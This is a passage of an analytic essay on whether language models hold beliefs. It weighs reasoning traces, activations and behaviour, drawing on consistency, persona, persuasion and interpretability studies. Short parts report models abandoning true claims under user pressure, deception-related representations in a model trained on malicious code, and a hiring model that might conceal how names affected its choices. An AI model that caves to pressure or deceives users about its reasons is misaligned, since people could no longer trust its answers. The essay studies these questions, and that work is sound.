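The study has 500 cases in each of three domains. The first is kidney disease, where the cases are patient profiles from a US health survey. The second is Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who is a werewolf. The model reads a game's transcript from one player's point of view and judges whether another player is a werewolf. In the third domain, the model reads the materials for a social-science experiment and predicts which of two conditions will produce the higher average response.

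Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, on a five-point scale, or as a choice between ranges. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the remaining 12 stated terms for saying yes in one of three ways:

- a threshold, such as screening if the probability of disease is at least 20%
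- costs, such as a missed case being four times as bad as an unnecessary screening
- a bet, such as winning four points if the patient has the disease and losing one if he doesn't

The right decision is the same in all three examples. The bet's expected gain is zero at a probability of 20% (0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0), so accepting it makes sense only when the probability is higher.

Smolin and Wilder link the belief to each yes-or-no decision with the formula

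logit Pr(*a* = 1) = α + β · logit(*z*)

Here *z* is the degree of belief, from 0 to 1, and *a* = 1 means the model says yes. The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of its odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The parameter β measures how strongly the decision depends on the belief, and α measures how inclined the model is to say yes regardless of the belief. If α is 0, β is 2 and *z* is 0.7, then logit(0.7) is about 0.85, doubling it gives about 1.69, and the probability of a yes is about 0.84. With a much larger β, the model would say yes almost every time when *z* is 0.7 and almost never when *z* is 0.3.

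Because β must be positive, a stronger belief can only make a yes more likely. Without restrictions like this, a single number could encode any pattern of answers, and the method would have the problem Egan sees in assigning a new map to every action. The numerical estimates fix the scale of *z* because, in the formula for them, they scatter around it.

### How well one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas on some cases and tested them on others. They inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. The nine models ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable of them, the predictions put two cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

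The predictions for strong models also stayed accurate on unfamiliar material. For example, after fitting the formula to thresholds and costs in Werewolf and the forecasting task, an observer could predict the same model's bets about kidney disease. Adding a second hidden quantity didn't improve predictions for any kind of model. This is evidence against one kind of fragmentation, in which a model uses one estimate for its reports and another for its bets.

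Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision framed another way. This difference largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models have degrees of belief but don't hold them as probabilities they can apply consistently.

They also tested how well a single question measures a model's belief. For the best models, the stated probability alone accounted for over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from all the other answers, but it was a poorer summary for weak models. A researcher can therefore learn most of what a strong model believes about cases like these by asking it for a probability.

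In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's decisions use information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30% chance of having a disease but recommends treatment more often for those who turn out to have it. Its decisions must be using information that isn't in its estimate. Yamin and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the estimate is the real belief of a roughly rational agent, whatever the agent's goals. It did happen on diagnostic tasks in four medical settings, though the effect was small for the strongest models.

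These results are good evidence that strong models have stable tendencies to answer and decide as if they had a single degree of belief. But the tendencies are narrow, since all 16 prompts concern one claim about one case, and a spreadsheet that calculated the patient's risk could also answer them consistently. A dispositionalist would also want to know whether the models drew further conclusions, such as that the patient should be careful with certain painkillers. Because the prompts told the models to reason before answering, the agreement may show that separate runs reach similar conclusions from the same profile, rather than that the conclusion was stored between runs.

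### Bets against the stated odds

Earlier studies found much less coherence. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) reported that models' estimates often broke the rules of probability in ways that resemble human errors. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open-weight models. It measured each model's confidence in events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus, then had the model bet on them at the market's odds.

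A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet on it if the market gives it 45%. Models often bet the other way. No model bet in line with its own estimate more than 79% of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models usually bet against theirs. All the models except Gemma could pick the right side of a bet on a fair coin, so most of them understood the task.

The model was told to form its own estimate when betting, so it may have acted on a new one. If its first estimate was close to the market's, a small change could reverse the bet. But the GPT models were on the wrong side most of the time, which random changes wouldn't cause, and this suggests a systematic influence. One candidate is the sample prompt for these bets, whose only worked example is a bet on "Yes".

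The conflict with Smolin and Wilder's results is also smaller than it looks. Their main formula has separate values of α and β for each kind of decision, so it can predict the decisions of a model that is consistently too reluctant to bet. Pal and colleagues count the same reluctance as an inconsistency. The two studies also tested different models, and Smolin and Wilder's strongest models are newer.

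Another of Pal's results is harder to explain away. The researchers gave models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis less well than the first. Responding sensibly to evidence is a large part of believing something, and Smolin and Wilder's main tests don't measure it because they give models all the information at once. But the models in Pal's test had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, which may have hidden how well they could use the new measurements.

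### One case, several lines of reasoning

A model writes different reasoning each time it considers a case, so its belief could vary from run to run. To measure this variation, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case without asking them for a probability, such as the probability that a certain player was a werewolf. They collected five pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases in every domain, then asked for the probability five separate times from the end of each piece.

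They calculated how much of the variation in a case's 25 estimates came from differences between branches:

ICC = variance between branches / (variance between branches + variance within branches)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the total variation in estimates that comes from differences between branches. Smolin and Wilder found an ICC of roughly 0.5, so about half of the variation depended on which reasoning the model had already written.

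In a second version, they asked all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning. Answers from one branch still helped predict answers from another branch of the same case, but other answers from the same branch were usually better predictors, sometimes much better.

The belief could belong to the trained model, whose weights are the same in every conversation, or to an instance, which is the model running on one particular text. The branches share their weights and the facts of the case, and they tend to agree, but each also has some views of its own.

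Whether a belief belongs to the trained model or to an instance of it may depend on the belief. A trained model can have a lasting belief that diabetes raises the risk of kidney disease, but it can hardly have had a belief about a particular 70-year-old man before it read his profile. Any belief about him must belong to an instance, even if most instances would reach the same view.

The reasoning text itself might also explain much of the difference in estimates between branches. If a branch contains the words "this player seems unusually defensive", any competent reader might raise their estimate. To test this, researchers could give one model's reasoning to another model and ask it for a probability. If the second model's estimates followed the branches just as closely, we would learn about the text from the differences between branches, but little about the model that wrote it.

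### Personas

A third candidate is the persona, the character a model plays, such as a helpful assistant. A persona could appear in many instances or change within one. The branching experiment doesn't test personas, but a study of contradictions provides some evidence about them.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked each model the same 175 questions 20 times. A model's answers can vary because the question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference, so the researchers chose short, clear questions with high stakes or an obviously better answer. Claude Opus 4.8 then grouped the 20 answers to each question into positions that no agent could sincerely hold at the same time. The researchers report the effective number of positions, which is 2 if the answers split evenly between two positions and about 1.2 if 19 agree and one doesn't.

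Standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Anthropic's Fable, averaged about 1.06. In these models, the same assistant seems to appear in nearly every conversation, so for many purposes it doesn't matter whether we attribute a belief to the persona or to the trained model.

The difference between a trained model and a single instance of it matters for models fine-tuned on narrow data. When Graham and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 "Who are you?" 20 times, it gave compatible answers, but a version fine-tuned to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. When they asked this version how it differed from other assistants, one answer mentioned generating malware and another said it was designed for writing romance. No single belief about itself fits all of the fine-tuned model's answers, though each instance might hold one.

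Even the persona can be less coherent than it seems. Other researchers had fine-tuned a model on harmless answers that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, and reported that it adopted his persona. But Graham and colleagues found that their version was as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. A character who believed he was Hitler wouldn't say the user was Hitler too. The training seems to have made the model mention Hitler in all sorts of contexts, rather than believe it was him.

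Researchers disagree about whether coherence improves with capability. Hägele and colleagues (2026) found that as models grow and reason for longer, random variation makes up a larger share of their errors. Graham and colleagues say the same data show the opposite trend by most conventional measures. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows, using questions on which every option is correct so that ability wouldn't affect the result. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, but size alone didn't.

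### Views that change during a conversation

If beliefs belong to instances, they may also change as an instance takes in more text. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured models' stated views and their choices in related tasks, such as which tool to use, before and after a long interaction. In one test, two models debated moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe to answer. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing. The table shows how often the stated views and the choices changed.

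| Model | Statements, after debate | Choices, after debate | Statements, after reading | Choices, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

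A model would probably make some of these changes if it answered the same question twice, and the percentages include those changes. But after reading, stated views tended to move in the political direction of the text, which chance wouldn't explain.

People also change their minds after a debate, and doing so isn't incoherent. The reading results are more troubling because the models don't seem to have responded mainly to relevant evidence. In a follow-up with fewer texts and questions, Geng and colleagues masked the 200 sentences most closely related to each question. With conservative texts, Grok 4's views changed in 90% of cases with or without the masking. It may have picked up a general outlook from the text, which looks more like taking on a persona than being convinced.

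In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested beliefs that should be much harder to change. They tried to persuade models that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 5. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model trained on text can't really know anything, and used the model's earlier concessions against it, but offered no evidence for the false claims.

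The first group of eight models, available in October 2025, included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eight gave in, usually within three to eight turns. When the user asked DeepSeek Reasoner to stop hiding behind its training data, it agreed and wrote, "The Earth is flat." The second group, from February 2026, included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some of these models rejected the appeals to friendship that had worked before, but gave in to longer arguments about what they could know.

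The newer models therefore did better, though it's hard to say by how much. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it accepted the false claim or suspended judgment in even one of five runs. They didn't try the same arguments on people or on less central beliefs. They take a core belief to be one that survives even when its holder can't answer an objection, as most people go on believing they have hands after losing an argument with a skeptic. By that standard, the results are evidence that these claims weren't core beliefs for the models.

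A model that writes "The Earth is flat" after a long argument may only be going along with the user. The researchers excluded answers that a model presented as hypothetical, but a model can play along without saying so. GPT-4o's further description of a flat world in which the Sun circles overhead like a lamp could also be fiction.

Smolin and Wilder's method could help show whether a model that concedes a point has changed its belief. In the debates and persuasion that Geng and colleagues studied, statements changed early while choices kept changing as the conversation went on, so a model can concede a point before acting on it. Researchers could have a model plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago, or bet on when a ship will drop below the horizon, straight after it has conceded that the Earth is flat. If its plans and bets assumed a flat Earth, there would be a good case that this instance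 had changed its belief, but if they still assumed a round one, only its statements would have changed.

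## Whether trace, activations or behavior should settle the question

Suppose DeepSeek Reasoner, after writing that the Earth is flat, planned a flight that makes sense only on a globe. To say what it believed about the Earth's shape, we would need a rule for weighing its statement against its plan. Under a trace-first rule, a model believes whatever it concludes in its reasoning, or whatever it states if it writes no trace. Under an activations-first rule, it believes something if it has an internal state with that content, and under a behavior-first rule, it holds the belief that best fits its answers and choices. Alternatively, we could give none of these sources final authority and accept that some cases have no yes-or-no answer.

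The table applies the four rules to six cases.

| Case | Trace first | Activations first | Behavior first | No single authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 reviews the options for "New World Order" after a probe has predicted B | No view until it concludes B | B from the start, if R1 uses what the probe found | B from the start, if R1 would answer B when interrupted | Inclined towards B, but hasn't yet judged that B is correct |
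| Qwen-3-8B defends B when a tag marks B as correct, but answers A without the tag | B | Unclear, since probes recover the hinted option even when a model rejects it | B with the tag, A without it | At most a judgment that B is correct while the tag is present |
| Opus 4.6 works out an area of 24 but answers 48 | 24 | Unclear, since the "say 48" feature may be only a habit | 48 by its final answer, 24 by its attempts to correct itself | 24, with a habit of writing 48 |
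| A model trained on a false law of gravity calculates with it but rejects it when criticizing a text | Whichever law it endorses at the time | Probably not the false law, going by truth probes | The false law in calculations, the true one in criticism | Different bodies of information for different tasks |
| Claude 4 Sonnet favors black and female candidates but never mentions race or gender | The contents of the résumé decide | Not measured in Claude | Being black or female counts in a candidate's favor | Sensitive to race and gender, with no known belief about ability |
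| DeepSeek Reasoner agrees under pressure that the Earth is flat | Flat, if it is sincere | Not measured | Unclear until it has to rely on the Earth's shape | Its statement has changed, and perhaps nothing else |

### Belief as sincere endorsement

*The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2017) uses "intellectualism" for the view that endorsing a claim on reflection is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. Saul Kripke held that if a normal English speaker reflects on a sentence and sincerely assents to it, they believe what it says. L. Jonathan Cohen held that to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when considering the matter, whether or not one is willing to act on it. On Cohen's account, Juliet could fully believe in equality even if that belief had no effect on her grading.

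Intellectualism easily explains how people know their own beliefs. Someone who wonders whether she believes that whales are mammals only has to think about whales and see what she concludes. If the belief also required her to act and react in certain ways, she would have to study her own conduct, and she might often be wrong. The view also fits how we report other people's beliefs. When we say what an absent colleague believes about a proposal, we usually mean what she would tell us if we asked her.

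If a language model endorses anything on reflection, the obvious place to look for it is the conclusion of its reasoning trace. On hard problems, the written steps also help produce that conclusion. R1's answers to graduate-level science questions became predictable only gradually, as it wrote. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) suppressed some of the representations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses for internal reasoning, then gave it grade-school math problems. Its accuracy fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They suggest that the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold in its activations.

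But a trace also contains guesses, objections and false starts, so researchers who use a trace-first rule have to separate sincere conclusions from the rest. This is easy in the triangle case, because Opus 4.6 wrote that 48 was an accident, but harder when DeepSeek Reasoner writes that the Earth is flat. Kripke's principle covers only sincere assent, and researchers can't tell from that sentence alone whether the model was sincere.

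### Why belief might also require acting accordingly

Schwitzgebel tests intellectualism on Daniel, a fictional graduate student who passionately argues that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as lawyers and professors. He votes accordingly and makes a point of tipping well. But he defers to doctors and engineers without thinking, and when he tells a man clearing tables that the work is as valuable as writing philosophy, he sounds condescending. If a well-dressed man interrupted a shop assistant who was helping a poorly dressed customer, Daniel would hardly notice, but he would find it rude if the poorly dressed man interrupted the well-dressed one.

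Daniel is a lot like Juliet. In his earlier paper, Schwitzgebel argued that an in-between verdict on such people makes better psychological sense. Here he argues that it is also a better way to use the word "belief". He thinks the facts about Daniel don't settle whether he believes in equal respect, just as the facts about a fetus don't settle whether it is a person, so we have to decide which use of the word serves us best. Since belief is one of the central concepts in philosophy, Schwitzgebel thinks the word should name the most important thing it could plausibly name. He thinks how people generally act, feel and reason matters more than what they endorse when they are careful. We can still say that Daniel *judges* that the workers deserve equal respect.

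His argument also has a moral side. If believing something requires living accordingly, Daniel can't credit himself with an admirable belief just because he sincerely agrees with it. Similarly, a company that credited a language model with believing in fairness because its output endorses fairness would have less reason to check whom the model rejects.

The argument also applies to non-moral beliefs. Schwitzgebel imagines someone who agrees, on reflection, that a line segment has as many points as all of space, but whose mathematical reasoning regularly assumes otherwise. An intellectualist could say that this person simply believes the claim, but on the pragmatic view they don't fully believe it. By that standard, a model that states the correct law of gravity but calculates with a false one wouldn't fully believe the correct law.

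The pragmatic view has a drawback, which Schwitzgebel acknowledges. We ascribe beliefs both to report what people would say and to predict what they will do, and usually one ascription serves both purposes. Someone who believes that a class starts at two will say so if asked and will turn up at two. In Daniel's case, the two purposes require different ascriptions. If a friend asks him whether he believes in equal respect, "yes" is the natural reply, and a long account of his reactions would miss the point of the question. But two custodians who remark behind his back that he doesn't think they deserve much respect are also partly right. We could distinguish two kinds of belief, one for each purpose, but Schwitzgebel doubts that tendencies like Daniel's divide so neatly, and he thinks the plain word "belief" would become ambiguous.

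The tonsil example shows the same difficulty in a model. "Qwen believes that the answer is C" accurately reports what its trace concluded, but anyone who used it to predict the reply would have been wrong, because Qwen answered D. Schwitzgebel's argument depends on what we care about, and he allows that some philosophers may have good practical reasons to use "belief" in the intellectualist way. A researcher checking a model's knowledge of anatomy might have such a reason. The argument therefore counts against letting the trace overrule all other evidence, but it doesn't justify ignoring the trace.

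### The case for looking inside

A model's activations produce both its trace and its answer, so they might explain why the trace supports C and the answer is D when neither text does. In the triangle case, for example, the "say 48" feature explained the 48 that Opus 4.6's reasoning left unexplained.

Representationalists similarly hold that a person's beliefs explain their tendencies to speak and act. The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum object to dispositional accounts of belief. According to Schwitzgebel's summary in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, they think a scientific account should examine the architecture underneath those tendencies and define belief in terms of it. Similarly, doctors once identified diseases by their symptoms but now often define them by their causes, so two patients with the same cough can have different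 illnesses.

Schwitzgebel defends the opposite view, which he calls superficialism: what someone believes depends entirely on facts near the surface. In his version, these facts are how the person tends to behave, consciously experience things, and move from one state of mind to another. Inner structure matters only because it supports these tendencies. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert consists in being outgoing, so someone with the same tendencies and a very different brain would be just as extraverted.

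To support this, Schwitzgebel imagines an alien whose internal workings are as different from ours as possible. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees and recoils in horror. It would never buy a pair, except as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most of us would say it believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. If we reserved "belief" for creatures built like us, we would need another word for what we share with the alien, and Schwitzgebel expects that we would find that word more useful. He replies to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum that studying human cognitive architecture yields a science of human minds, and that it shouldn't lead us to deny that machines or aliens have beliefs merely because they work differently.

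This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a believer must be built like a human. But a representationalist could require only that some internal state, whatever it is made of, serves as a premise in inference and guides action. The alien could meet that condition, so the two sides would disagree only about systems that have all the right tendencies but no such state. Researchers can learn from activations without settling that disagreement, because they can never observe all of a model's tendencies. A superficialist can use a probe's output to predict what a model would do in untested situations, much as a doctor might use a brain scan to help predict how a patient will behave.

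Having an internal representation of something also isn't enough for believing it. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out that imagining represents things too. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake if they aren't one, but someone who falsely believes it does. If a network is trained only to predict text, its internal states succeed when they help it predict, even if they represent the world falsely. Hofweber and colleagues therefore doubt that such a network has beliefs. They think that further training for truthfulness could give its states the aim of being true, and so turn them into beliefs.

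They admit that the connection is uncertain, because human raters can reward only what they believe is true. But if they are right that a belief must aim at truth, researchers can't identify one from activations alone, because what a representation aims at depends on how the model was trained. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, but that having beliefs also requires stable dispositions to act. They find the evidence for those dispositions inconclusive.

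### Activations that point in different directions

An activations-first rule also assumes that a model's internal states give one answer. Gurnee and colleagues produced a case in which they didn't. They were looking for representations that a model could put into words, and they developed a method called the Jacobian lens to find them. For each layer *l*, they calculated

*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

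Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the activation vector at layer *l* for token *t*, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the last layer's vector for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change at layer *l* would alter the last layer's vector. The researchers averaged it over many tokens in a thousand texts. They multiplied an activation vector by *J*(*l*) and used the logit lens to convert the result into word probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Multiplying by *J*(*l*) makes the logit lens readings more reliable in earlier layers.

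Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although that word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the representation of "spider" for that of "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps changed the answer as expected on 70% of 50 similar questions. At least some of these representations therefore work as premises, as representationalism requires.

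In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the representation of "Spanish" for "French" while it processed a question about the passage. Asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French". Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. The researchers found the same pattern across eight passages.

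The model took the passage to be in French if we go by the representation that controls its reports, but in Spanish if we go by whatever kept it writing in Spanish. An intellectualist would presumably choose the representation behind the reports, while someone who wants to predict the next paragraph would choose the other. This is the same disagreement as the one about Juliet, over whether to count what she concludes or how she reacts, applied to the model's internal representations.

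Information can also guide a model without appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a text with lines of roughly equal length. When they asked for the number of characters in a line, the model answered 46. After they replaced its representations of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties, it answered 65. When the model continued the text instead, it broke the lines in about the right place, even though the lens showed no numbers, and the same swap made no difference.

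The part of the activations that the model can readily verbalize never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer. In one test, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers split the representation of a different item into a verbalizable part and a remainder, then swapped in each part separately. The verbalizable part moved that item into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder. An ordinary probe could draw on either part, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the model could report what the probe detects.

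Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the verbalizable part to the thoughts that a reader can describe, as opposed to the brain activity that adjusts her posture. The comparison suggests that one could defend the activations-first rule by denying that the processes that keep the model producing Spanish are beliefs. Speaking a language is a skill, and a person who misnamed the language she was speaking wouldn't have a second belief just because she spoke it well. This may be right, but it relies on a view about what beliefs are for, and we can't get that view from the activations.

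The experiment also doesn't show that Claude's internal states normally disagree in this way, because the researchers created the conflict by intervening. The lens finds only concepts that the model can name with a single token, and it doesn't show how they are connected. For example, it might show "spider", "legs" and "eight", but not the claim that spiders have eight legs.

### Which behavior counts

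The main argument for going by behavior is that people usually want to know what a system will do. For this purpose, simple questions can work surprisingly well, as when a capable model's stated probability of kidney disease predicted its screening decisions and bets. Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring the strength of a model's belief from how likely it is to answer yes:

*cr*(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / [*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*)]

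Here *as*(*p*) is the total probability that the model gives to all the ways of agreeing when asked whether *p* is the case, and *ds*(*p*) is the total for all the ways of disagreeing. If a model has a 60% chance of agreeing, a 20% chance of disagreeing, and a 20% chance of avoiding the question, the strength of its belief is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. They leave out answers such as "I am quite sure" so that they can check whether a model's expressions of confidence match the strength of its belief.

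Schwitzgebel sets a more demanding test. He thinks real belief may require consciousness, so he introduces "belief\*" for systems that have the right behavioral tendencies, whether or not they are conscious. A language model believes\* something if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it where it is relevant, rarely denies it or claims not to know, and draws the obvious conclusions. These tendencies must also be fairly stable unless the model gets new evidence. In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron and then, a few lines later in the same reply, cobalt. That model is now old, and he thought even models of that time did well on common knowledge, such as the capital of France.

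Behavior can't settle much, however, until we decide which behavior counts, because writing a trace is behavior just as giving a final answer is. Anyone who concludes from Opus 4.6's final answer that it believed 48 is giving that answer more weight than the rest of the output, and needs a reason for doing so.

We also have to decide in which circumstances behavior counts as evidence of belief. Schwitzgebel notes that a person who finds plaid dungarees hideous might wear them to put off an unwanted suitor. We don't count this against her belief because we know what she would do in ordinary circumstances. It's less clear which circumstances are ordinary for a language model. They might be a quiz without hints, a conversation with a user who keeps objecting, or a hiring task with a long description of the company. Qwen-3-8B answered A in one setting and B in another, and we can't tell from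 the two answers alone which setting revealed its view.

What an action shows about belief also depends on what the agent wants. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's account, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Qwen's reply about tonsils suggests that it believed D if it wanted to give the correct answer, but the same reply is compatible with a firm belief in C if it wanted the user to stop objecting. Researchers can narrow down the possibilities by changing the incentives, but they have to infer the belief and the desire together.

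### Giving none of them the last word

The remaining option is to treat the trace, the activations and the behavior as evidence and describe what they jointly support. Sometimes the answer is clear: Opus 4.6 believed that the area was 24, if it believed anything about the triangle, since a trained habit explains the 48. In other cases the answer is more complicated, and critics might complain that "it depends" avoids the question. They are right unless the complicated descriptions predict something.

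An in-between verdict can predict behavior if it specifies which tendencies are present. Saying that GPT-4 only partly believed that women are as good at management as men would predict little on its own. But suppose we add that it rejected sexist statements and usually judged individual women fairly, yet tended to choose the man when dividing two jobs between a man and a woman. We should then expect it to favor men when it picks one of two candidates for promotion, and to treat women more fairly when it reviews one candidate at a time. If neither happened, the description would be wrong.

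Fragmentation, by contrast, predicts consistent answers within each kind of task. If the model trained on a false law of gravity has separate bodies of information for calculation and for criticism, it should use the false law to work out the orbit of an unfamiliar moon and reject that law in a textbook it has never seen. If its calculations switched unpredictably between the false law and the true one, an in-between description would fit better. Smolin and Wilder's results counted against fragmentation, because one hidden number predicted a model's estimates and bets as well as two did.

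Finally, an ascription can be correct for one purpose and not for another. Schwitzgebel recommends ascribing belief\* to a language model whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose. In his example, if a robot that assists nurses goes straight to the drawer where it left the pills, a nurse can say that it thinks they are there. She can still use that description to predict where it will look if someone has secretly moved them. She doesn't need to know whether the robot could explain why pills belong in drawers, but an engineer planning to have it reorganize the storeroom might need to.

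This wouldn't be acceptable if people could choose a purpose to suit the answer they wanted. A company might announce that its hiring model believes race is irrelevant, and later explain that it was only describing what the model says. But if customers reasonably used the statement to predict how the model would treat applicants, the statement has to serve that purpose, and the hiring results would count against it. An ascription also has to predict new behavior, not just summarize the behavior that prompted it.

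This approach takes more work than the other rules. A researcher can read a trace in minutes, but finding out how a belief affects other tasks may take hundreds of prompts, and some questions will still have no clear answer. For many everyday purposes, it's reasonable to ask a model what it thinks and accept the reply. The extra work is worthwhile mainly when the sources conflict and someone is about to act on the answer.

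### When a false statement is a lie

Hofweber and colleagues define lying as asserting something contrary to what one believes. Someone who misreads a map and gives a tourist wrong directions isn't lying, because she believes what she says. To call a model's false statement a lie, we therefore need to know what the model believed, and the four rules can give different answers.

In a 2023 example, a model answered that the singer Sting was a police officer while a truth probe favored "no". If the answer reflected the model's belief, the model made a mistake. If the probe detected what the model believed, the answer contradicted that belief and may have been a lie. The model might also have been following a common pattern of words without any settled view about Sting, so we can't call it a liar without better evidence about its belief.

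Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't work for models that can lie. It takes a model's belief from its answers, so a model that confidently gave a false answer would count as believing that answer. They conclude that to make sense of lying, we would have to identify a model's beliefs independently of the text it produces, and they are unsure whether anyone can.

That requirement may be too strict. We often catch human liars through other things they say and do, as when a salesman praises a car's brakes to a customer but warns his sister not to buy it. Researchers could likewise compare a model's statement with what it says and does when it has no reason to mislead. If it told a customer that a product was safe but assumed the product was dangerous when planning a recall, that would be good evidence of a lie. This method would fail if the model misled everyone consistently,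 and activations might then be the only evidence.

A contrary belief isn't enough to make an answer a lie either, since Opus 4.6 answered 48 against its own calculations but openly called the answer an accident. Lying also seems to require something like an intention to mislead. Gurnee and colleagues report a possible sign of such an intention in a model trained to write malicious code, where the Jacobian lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick". These words suggest that the model represented something about deception, but we can't tell from them alone which claim it believed to be false. The absence of such words wouldn't prove that a model was honest, since Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practiced harmful behavior might bypass the representations their method detects.

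Whether a model is lying or mistaken affects how people should respond. Better information may correct a model that is mistaken about a drug's side effects, but it won't help if the model knows the side effects and conceals them, and users then have a reason to doubt its other answers. Treating an honest error as a lie could also do harm, because developers might train the model to hide signs of conflict instead of correcting the facts.

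The hiring study leaves this question open because its résumé experiments didn't test whether Claude believed that names had affected its decisions. Suppose Claude rejected Todd Baker partly because of his name, and Baker asked whether his name had played any part. If Claude said no, its answer would be false, but it would be a lie only if Claude believed the name had mattered.
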